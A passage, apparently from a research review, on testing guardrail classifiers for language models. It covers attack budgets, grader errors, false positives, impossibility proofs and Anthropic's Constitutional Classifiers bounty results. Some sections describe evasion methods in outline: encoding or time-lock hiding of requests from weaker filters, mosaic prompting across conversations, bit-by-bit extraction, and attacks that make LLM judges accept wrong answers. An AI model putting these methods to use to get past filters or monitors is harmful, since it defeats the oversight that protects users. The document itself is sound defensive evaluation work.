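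In practice, attempts are rarely independent, which hurts the defender in two ways. First, testers' attempts tend to resemble one another. If 300 attempts are really 30 versions each of 10 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 10 independent attempts, and 10 failures only rule out success rates above 26%. Second, an attacker can build each attempt on the last. In the invented example with two parts, 50 attempts without feedback have a 39% chance of success, while 50 attempts with feedback have about a 97% chance.

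The ICML benchmark shows how much the number of rounds can affect the result. After the first round, the success rates were 0.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. The rates were still rising when Jain and colleagues stopped, which they did only to limit the cost.

Repetition alone could account for most of this rise, since a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 14% over 15 independent attempts. The comparison between attackers with and without a record of earlier attempts is much better evidence of learning. Under either explanation, a test that stops after one round gives a developer a poor basis for deciding how far to trust a defence.

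A useful report gives the attack's success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and shows whether the rate has levelled off. It should also state how much time or money the attempts took, since a thousand automated queries may be cheaper than an afternoon of an expert's work.

### Check the grader, and find out what did the refusing

In most automated tests, another language model grades each attack as a success or a failure. If this grader wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, 300 failed attempts would produce three false successes on average, enough to make a sound defence look breakable. A grader that misses real successes makes a defence look stronger than it is.

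*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the attacker's access and limits the number of rounds, but its formal set-up assumes that the grader is reliable. Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Coin Flip*, an entry in a testing company's vulnerability database, warns that automated graders inflate attack success rates. It adds that using several graders together doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

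Fixed rules can also misjudge results. Jain and colleagues used rules to check for things like a secret code in a reply. These rules could miss a secret that a model quoted while refusing, or count the defence as having failed when a model approved code that it had first repaired. Their published success rates after 15 rounds are 8.3% to 19.0% in the abstract on the conference's website, but 7.9% to 16.8% in the full paper.

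People should read a sample of the results, including the apparent failures. Where successes are rare, they can read every one. Some outputs may be neither successes nor failures. In Young's test, two of the guard models answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

Even a correctly graded refusal may not come from the guardrail, since the main model can refuse too. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This takes no extra work, because a guardrail returns its own fixed message when it blocks a prompt. They put WildGuard, an open text classifier, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test.

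When the requests were in disguised text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the requests arrived as images, which WildGuard can't read, every refusal came from the models. In a third version, the researchers gave WildGuard the plain requests behind the disguised text. It blocked 98 of them, and attack success, which had been between 25% and 48%, fell to 1%.

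A deployed guardrail wouldn't have the plain request recorded in the benchmark. Yet the researchers found published test code that can't distinguish that request from what the attacker sent, so anyone who reuses the code may give the defence the plain request without noticing. For another defence, the largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points with the plain request. Without it, that benefit was 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

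Testers can catch both problems by giving the guardrail exactly the input it would receive in deployment and by running the same attacks without it. On one model that readily answered requests sent as images, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail. With two text-only guardrails, they succeeded 59% and 61% of the time, and with a guardrail that could read images, 2%. Comparing success rates with and without the guardrail is more informative than measuring the share of requests refused, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway.

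### Measure false positives at the same threshold

A classifier that blocks everything catches every attack. A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could quote the catch rate from a strict setting and the false positive rate from a lenient one.

The most accurate classifier in a published comparison may flag too many harmless prompts to be usable at the setting tested. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy in Young's test but flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts. That is roughly ninety times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set, and Qwen3Guard would have to miss more attacks to meet such a limit. A community version of Llama Guard flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts, but it caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

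The choice of harmless prompts matters almost as much. Zhang, Guan and colleagues used both ordinary prompts and ones chosen because they look suspicious. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful text requests, but their figures imply that it also blocked about 78% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts and 13% of the ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 caught only 81 of the harmful requests, but it blocked only about 10% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones. Someone who saw only the catch rates would pick WildGuard, which would be the wrong choice for most services.

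A test should report the attack success rate and the false positive rate separately rather than just add them together. Zhang, Hu and colleagues define the defender's goal as minimising the sum of the two, which gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks, one point of false positives is about 100,000 interrupted exchanges, while one point of attack success is a single attack.

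### Retest after every fix

Developers normally respond to a successful attack by changing the defence. The easiest way to test the change is to run the same attack again, but a failed rerun is weak evidence that the new defence is robust. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each three times against the same model. Only 67% of the replays worked, even though the model had not changed. Against the other two models, 11.8% worked. Old attacks are much less effective when the target changes, so a new version can look safer than it is.

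Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked language models used as judges and reported a 99% success rate. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* says that retraining a judge on such attacks can reduce that rate to near zero, but it doesn't mention whether anyone then ran a new attack on the retrained judge.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the paper behind the claim, does describe another round. It studied judges that mark answers to questions, mostly in mathematics, as right or wrong, and its attack made them accept wrong answers. The paper didn't test whether the attack could get harmful content past a safety filter, so its figures are at best indirect evidence about guardrails.

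Retraining one of these judges, Omni-Judge, cut the success rate of attack texts like those in its training data from 99.1% to 0.0%, which is presumably where the claim comes from. But the success rate of attack texts found using other families of models rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. A broader mix of training examples lowered that rate to 10.0%. When the judge was retrained on another mix, familiar attack texts succeeded 0.67% of the time and unfamiliar ones 99.92%, so a retest on only familiar attacks would have made the defence look near-perfect.

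Li and colleagues reran their search on retrained judges. It failed in all 50 cases with Omni-Judge and all 807 with Qwen3-30B, a larger judge. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence because the search had found very little of use even on the original version. The Qwen3-30B result is stronger evidence because the search had completely defeated the original. The researchers also collected 3,954 new attack texts using two other models, and these had a 12.3% success rate against Omni-Judge after the broader retraining.

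There is also some evidence from a different kind of pressure, in which the researchers trained a small model by rewarding it whenever Qwen3-30B approved its answers. The model learned to exploit the original judge on a large scale in 5 of 10 runs on one set of maths problems, but in none of the 10 runs with the retrained judge.

Retraining helped even though the attacker adapted. But the attack success rate was "near zero" only for familiar attacks and a repeat of the same search. New attack texts from other sources worked about one time in eight, and nobody tried a new method designed for the retrained judge. Kanwat's retrained safety guard mostly failed against a search guided by its own score, so it would be unwise to expect the lower rate to hold against every kind of search.

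A fix can also shift the false positive rate, so testers need to measure that again too. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment even if the developer has changed nothing, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

### The objection that every defence fails against an unlimited attacker

A developer might complain that these rules decide the result in advance, because skilled people with the design, detailed feedback and enough time will probably get past any classifier. If every defence fails the test, the results can't help anyone choose between defences.

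This complaint is fair when tests report only whether an attack eventually worked. It is much weaker when they report how much effort the attack took, because defences differ a good deal on that measure. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says that every system the AI Security Institute tested remained vulnerable, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown this increase, since every system would still have failed.

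*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-team members try to get them answered. The developer plots how many requests each member has gotten answered against the time spent, then adjusts these curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans, which force attackers to spend time opening new accounts. The developer extends the curves into a smooth trend and uses it to estimate whether the expected harm stays below a chosen limit.

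Giving the red team generous access makes sense because a few weeks of work by experts who know the design can stand in for much longer efforts by outsiders. Their failure would be fairly strong evidence of robustness. If they succeed, the developer can repeat the test with the access a real attacker would have and see how much harder the attack becomes. That result is useful as long as the developer doesn't present it as evidence of protection against someone who knows the design.

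Extrapolating the curves is the riskiest part, since a red team may find nothing for days and then discover a single method that gets the model to answer every request. A smooth trend fitted to the days without findings would miss that. Estimating harm from attacker effort is harder still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but says that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

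## Do mathematical proofs show that filters must fail?

Testing can reveal holes in a filter but can't show that none are left, so some researchers have tried to prove that every filter must have them. Three of these proofs are directly relevant to guardrail classifiers. They rest on different assumptions, and all three support narrower conclusions than a title like Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests.

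### An argument from Gödel

In 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a press release about the proof, NIST announced that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Help Net Security reported in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* that an attacker only has to find a prompt that breaks the guardrails.

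The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most long texts have no program much shorter than the text itself. The argument has four steps:

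1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore have no program that short.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one particular prompt. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it.
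4. The search program is itself short. Only the number n in it varies, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. A short program would then have printed a prompt that has no short program, which is a contradiction.

There are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't prove. These statements are about how long a program must be to print a prompt. A filter can decide whether a prompt is forbidden without that length, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow.

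A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "anthrax" forbids infinitely many prompts, so all four steps apply to it. Yet a one-line program that looks for the word enforces the policy perfectly. The policy would be a poor one, since people can discuss anthrax without naming it. Step 3 also assumes that the search program can tell which prompts are forbidden, which is what a perfect filter would do.

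Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. He points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through every possible prompt, but this is a practical limit that doesn't depend on Gödel.

His conclusion may still be true of policies that depend on meaning. The paper also argues informally that language is ambiguous enough to give attackers endless ways to hide their intentions. For example, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. This argument and the successful attacks on published defences support his view better than the theorem does.

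### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Developers run filters on every exchange, so they usually make the filters smaller and faster than the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can let through messages that the main model can decode but the filter can't. The filter is like a mail clerk who has ten seconds to check each letter, and the main model is like a recipient who has all afternoon. A letter in a code that takes an hour to solve will get past the clerk, and the recipient can still read it. The clerk might reject anything that looks like code, so the sender also has to make the letter look ordinary.

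For the code, the proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means starting with r, squaring it t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The number n is the product of two secret primes. As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to do all t squarings in order, and extra processors don't help.

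The maker of the puzzle has a shortcut because they know the prime factors of n. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, a solver squares 2 ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are enormous and t can be in the billions.

The proof then runs as follows:

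1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the main model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The locked request looks like random digits.
2. Language models use random digits to choose among possible next words. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt this way, with the locked request in place of the random digits.
3. A specially constructed main model works back from the wording to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the request.
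4. A filter that could distinguish this prompt from innocent ones could also distinguish the puzzle from random digits without doing the squarings. The proof assumes that this is impossible, as many cryptographers believe.

The theorem applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. If the model has time for t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if t is a trillion and ε is one half, the limit is a million steps. The theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's time, or 100 billion steps, although nobody knows how such a filter could solve a puzzle that takes a trillion steps.

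A more serious limitation is that the main model in step 3 is built specially for the proof. Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, explained the proof in a lecture at MIT in April 2026. According to the lecture notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), *Lecture 18*, the theorem shows that every honest model has an altered version that a much weaker filter can't make safe, not that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. This matters much more to a regulator or customer who has to filter a model they can't inspect than to a company that filters a model it trained itself. Ball and colleagues have the first kind of case in mind.

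Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, adds small experiments on 1,097 public jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 66% to 88% when the researchers encoded them. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, let through 79% as written and 78% to 92% encoded. The encodings were far simpler than time-lock puzzles. The experiments show that small guards often miss text they can't decode, but they don't test the theorem.

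In an October 2025 paper described by Quanta Magazine, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze used disguised requests to get forbidden answers from three commercial systems, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to Quanta, the filters couldn't decode the requests but the models could. Ball and colleagues instead treat the result as a failure of the models' safety training. Outsiders can't easily tell which safeguard failed, so this is only partial evidence about filters.

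### Does a stronger filter close the gap?

The time-lock proof wouldn't apply to a filter as capable as the main model, because that filter would have time to solve the puzzle. Marinov and Fitzgerald write that such a filter "is not ruled out", but they give reasons for doubt. An attacker could design inputs to fool the filter itself, and making the filter trustworthy is as hard as making the model trustworthy. Anyone who had such a filter could also use it in place of the model.

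That last point is weaker than it looks, because a developer can run the same model twice, once to answer and once to judge, for roughly twice the compute. The second copy is still useful, although it may fail on the same inputs as the first.

Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with realistic computing power can recognise the harmful prompts. Extra time or computing power doesn't make up for lacking the key. This result is relevant to a sabotaged model, and much less so to ordinary jailbreaks.

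Another way to avoid the problem is to read the main model's activations with a probe, as Anthropic's deployed system already does. The theorem doesn't cover probes, because the filters in the proof read only prompts and answers. A probe can look for signs of a disguised request in the activations after the main model has decoded it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires both access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself. Their theorem shows that filters without these advantages fail on some models, but not that filters with them succeed. A probe, which reads the model's activations, may still miss a request if the model represents it in a way unlike the examples developers fit the probe to, or if the probe reads the activations before the model has decoded the text.

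Another way around the puzzle is to filter the model's answer, which needs no decoding if it is in plain language. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But it assumes that the harm is hard to see in the answer and emerges only later. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Readable instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to that case, unless the user gets the model to disguise its answer too.

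### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already studied disguised answers. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user asks for, such as encryption, and that the filter sees only the result. For any forbidden text and any harmless one, some such transformation turns the first into the second. The filter therefore can't rule out that a soup recipe is a forbidden answer in disguise. It must either allow every text or, if it has to block everything that might be forbidden, block every text.

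The conclusion depends on a very strict rule about what to block. A filter allowed to take small risks would let the soup recipe through and usually be right. The user must also tell the model which transformation to apply, and a classifier that reads the whole exchange can see that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't apply to such classifiers. Ball and colleagues add that the result relies on the model and the user sharing a secret that the filter doesn't know, whereas their own time-lock construction needs no shared secret.

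Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in a given way. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program tests the even numbers above 2 one after another and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have never found such a number, but they haven't proved that none exists, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe.

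A filter can deal with this by refusing any program it can't verify, but it will then refuse some safe ones. Glukhov and colleagues also note that real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every program checkable, although a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. From simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he concludes that the hard cases come from deliberate design and are not typical. This offers little reassurance about adaptive attackers, because they would look for the hard cases.

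### What a bypass costs

Even if every step of these arguments held for every real system, they would show only that some bypass exists, not how hard it is to find. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually needed a few dozen queries, but no theorem implies that figure or rules out a filter that would take millions of queries to bypass.

Vassilev stresses that his proof does not give attackers a method for getting past filters. In NIST's press release, he recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and plans for limiting damage and recovering quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

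Most ordinary software is in a similar position. Companies rarely prove that a browser or an operating system has no flaws, and Rice's theorem also applies to virus scanners. People still use these products because finding a new flaw takes work and the supplier can fix it. Vassilev makes the same comparison with zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that only the attacker knows about. In traditional software, these have often required the resources of a state.

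However, he thinks AI systems are harder to protect, because attackers can express the same intention in almost unlimited ways. Fixes are also less dependable. A programmer can often remove a flaw from ordinary code completely, but the retrained judge that Li and colleagues tested still accepted some new attack texts.

### Harmful tasks divided into harmless parts

An attack that Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting works even against a filter that never misjudges an exchange. A user divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, asks for them in separate conversations and combines the answers. Even a filter with all the model's abilities and full access to its activations would correctly label each exchange harmless. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious programs whose separate functions also have ordinary uses. They credit the idea to Isaac Asimov, who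 imagined several robots unknowingly poisoning someone by each doing an innocent part of the job.

A user can divide any text like this, even into single letters, but has to know how the parts fit together. Someone who asks for a forbidden text letter by letter must already know the text and gains nothing. The attack is most useful to people who already have much of the expertise, such as a programmer who is missing a few functions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the attack can require a knowledgeable user and that the risk has to be judged case by case. They also warn that the model may supply the overall plan, though a filter might recognise a request for the plan more easily than a request for one part.

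In the most extreme case, the output filter allows only two answers. A user could treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the input filter let the instructions through. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. That many near-identical requests from one account would be easy to notice, but splitting the text into five useful parts would be much harder to spot.

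Blocking the parts is rarely a good answer, because nearly everyone who asks for one has an ordinary reason. Linking a user's conversations is more promising. If 1 user in 100 asks for each of a task's five parts for ordinary reasons, and those requests are independent, only 1 user in 10 billion would ask for all five by chance, so the combination would be a strong warning sign. The real signal is weaker because the requests are related, and a security engineer might need all five in the same month. An attacker can also spread the parts over several accounts or companies and find some of them with a search engine, so that no single company sees the pattern.

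Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. They also describe a stricter option, in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance and could, in principle, check every combination. The model would then be little more than a lookup table, and there could be far too many combinations to check. If the parts are combined inside a tool that the provider controls, ordinary software can check the resulting action before carrying it out, but it can't check what users assemble from the answers on their own computers.

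## What have the strongest deployed classifiers achieved?

Anthropic has published more evidence about its Constitutional Classifiers than most companies have about their own filters. These classifiers check conversations with Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they target jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues described the second in January 2026. Both teams, from Anthropic, aimed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. They reasoned that someone with no training in weapons would need detailed help with many separate steps and couldn't check the answers. A universal jailbreak could therefore help that person much more than a trick that works on one question.

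### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic builds a classifier in five steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The allowed list keeps the classifier from flagging the whole subject.
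2. A language model without refusal training writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents further attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless questions and answers.
5. They fine-tune two language models on the labelled examples, one to check inputs and one to check outputs.

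If a new danger appears, the developers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand, but they still have to retrain the classifier.

The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. One high estimate is enough to do this, so the training gradually gives more importance to the highest estimate so far. If p_t is the classifier's estimate after token t, the training uses

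(1 − ω)·p_t + ω·max(p_1, …, p_t),

where ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the start of training, the value used for the third token is 0.2. By the end it is 0.7, because in real use the second token might already have stopped the answer. The team didn't use the maximum from the beginning because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

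### Two rounds of attacks on the first generation

Anthropic tested a prototype with red-teamers recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming the system (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions.

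The attackers submitted 113 reports. No report showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although nine showed more than six answers at that level. One apparent complete success depended on a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the software around a classifier as well as in the classifier itself, and Cunningham and colleagues now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

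The classifiers did most of the blocking. The researchers reran a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts on different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed many questions so much that the answers no longer contained the dangerous information.

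However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate no company could accept in a product. The bounty programme therefore showed that a classifier could resist thousands of hours of attacks if it was allowed to block that much ordinary traffic.

Willison also criticised the choice of goal, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model of a weapons project that has many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, and one missing answer ruined the project, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers' own version also allows for partial answers, and they call it an illustration, not an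 estimate. Willison's objection is stronger for attackers who already know most of the steps, since an expert who needs just one answer has a 60% chance of getting it in this model.

The team then built a version that people could use. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, and its constitution listed many more harmless topics. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

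The 4.4% comes from a static test. Some of the prompts were new to the classifiers, and some were designed to get past classifiers in general, but nobody revised them in response to this system's refusals. The low refusal rate also depended on the narrow subject. When the researchers used the same method with rules for all four kinds of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic followed this with a public challenge that did let attackers adapt. According to Anthropic's report, 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

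The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker could work for longer than a week, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day.

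The filter that blocked over 95% of attacks in the static test therefore failed at least once within a week of public attacks. It was still far harder to beat than the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, which a successful search typically beat in a few dozen queries.

### Checking the answer together with the question

After the challenge, Anthropic's researchers found further weaknesses in the two-classifier design. The input classifier checked only the question, and the output classifier checked only the answer, but an answer's meaning can depend on the question. For example, "Yes, twice a day with food" could be good or terrible medical advice. Attackers found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless on its own.

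Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads both the user's prompt and the model's answer. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in the context of the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The classifier stores its computations on the prompt so that it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch.

For the new design, the researchers gave their existing input classifier both sides of the conversation, and it worked well without special training. However, it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it to read answers as well increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50%.

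### Reducing the cost

To save money, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the large one in a two-stage cascade. The small classifier, about a third of the size, read every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from the cascade, because an updated version of the large classifier was already three times cheaper by itself.

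The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it had to read everything. The team therefore replaced it with a probe, which uses the same kind of formula as the simple probe described earlier but calculates a score at every token:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all the model's layers (its successive stages of computation), and W and b are again fitted numbers. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)), turns the score z_t into a probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

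A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the team therefore averages the scores of the last M tokens, with M set to 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 4 and the system flags an average above 3. Scores of 0, 0, 8 and 0 have an average of 2, so the system ignores the spike. Scores of 4, 5, 4 and 5 have an average of 4.5, so it flags them. In real use, the system keeps a running average instead:

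e_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·e_(t−1),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly old scores lose their influence. This requires the system to remember only one number per conversation.

Training the probe raises another problem, because each example has one label for the entire exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them might later turn to weapons. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for both. The team avoids this by giving each token a weight in the training:

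w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ).

The sum runs over all the tokens in the conversation, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the value the team used, a token with an average score of 2 gets about 148 times the weight of a token with a score of −3. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the conversation becomes harmful later. In a harmless conversation, the same weights penalise high scores heavily, which is useful because one false alarm can cut off the answer to an innocent user.

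The team compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as its large one. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would be a problem for chemists and biologists.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the balance between the two on the same data they used to report the results, which may exaggerate the benefit slightly, though equal weights did nearly as well. In the final system, the combined score for an escalated exchange is

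z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give a combined score of −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can cancel a false alarm from the probe.

### What red-teamers found in each system

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by how often red-teamers found a high-risk vulnerability. They count an attack as one if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old system in the table is the team's own rebuild of the first generation.

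| System | Model it guarded | Red-teaming queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
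| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Their one high-risk finding took 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks had reached that threshold against the old system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one had reached it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

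The number of findings per query falls at each step, but there were very few findings. A single finding in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the old system. Combining the three newer systems, which had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, gives somewhat better evidence. If they were no better than the old system, a gap this large in their favour would appear by chance about one time in 20. That calculation assumes that the findings were independent, but attackers may well have reused their own ideas.

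For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal methods, and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the true improvement could be larger than the table suggests. The models behind the classifiers changed too, but the researchers think the classifiers affected the results much more.

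The time per finding doesn't show the same steady progress. High-risk findings took 33 hours on average against the cascade, less than against the exchange classifier. The researchers point out that the final system had the longest minimum time, 30 hours. But that system had only one finding, so its minimum is just the time that finding took, while a system with 13 findings has more chances to produce a quick one.

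The reduction in computation is much clearer. The final system needs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that price, a company has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% published for the first-generation system in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly less than the final system. Most of the improvement therefore came before the probe was added, from changes such as better thresholds.

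All these figures come from the developer, Anthropic, which chose the questions, paid the attackers and used language models to grade the answers. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no attack on the cascade that got every question answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

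The footnote shows that a bounty programme can miss attacks that other people can find. The claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for the final system is based on the same kind of programme, so it deserves the same caution. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that it produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also beat GPT-5's input classifier, though it triggered many flags.

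### Whether jailbreaks spoil the answers

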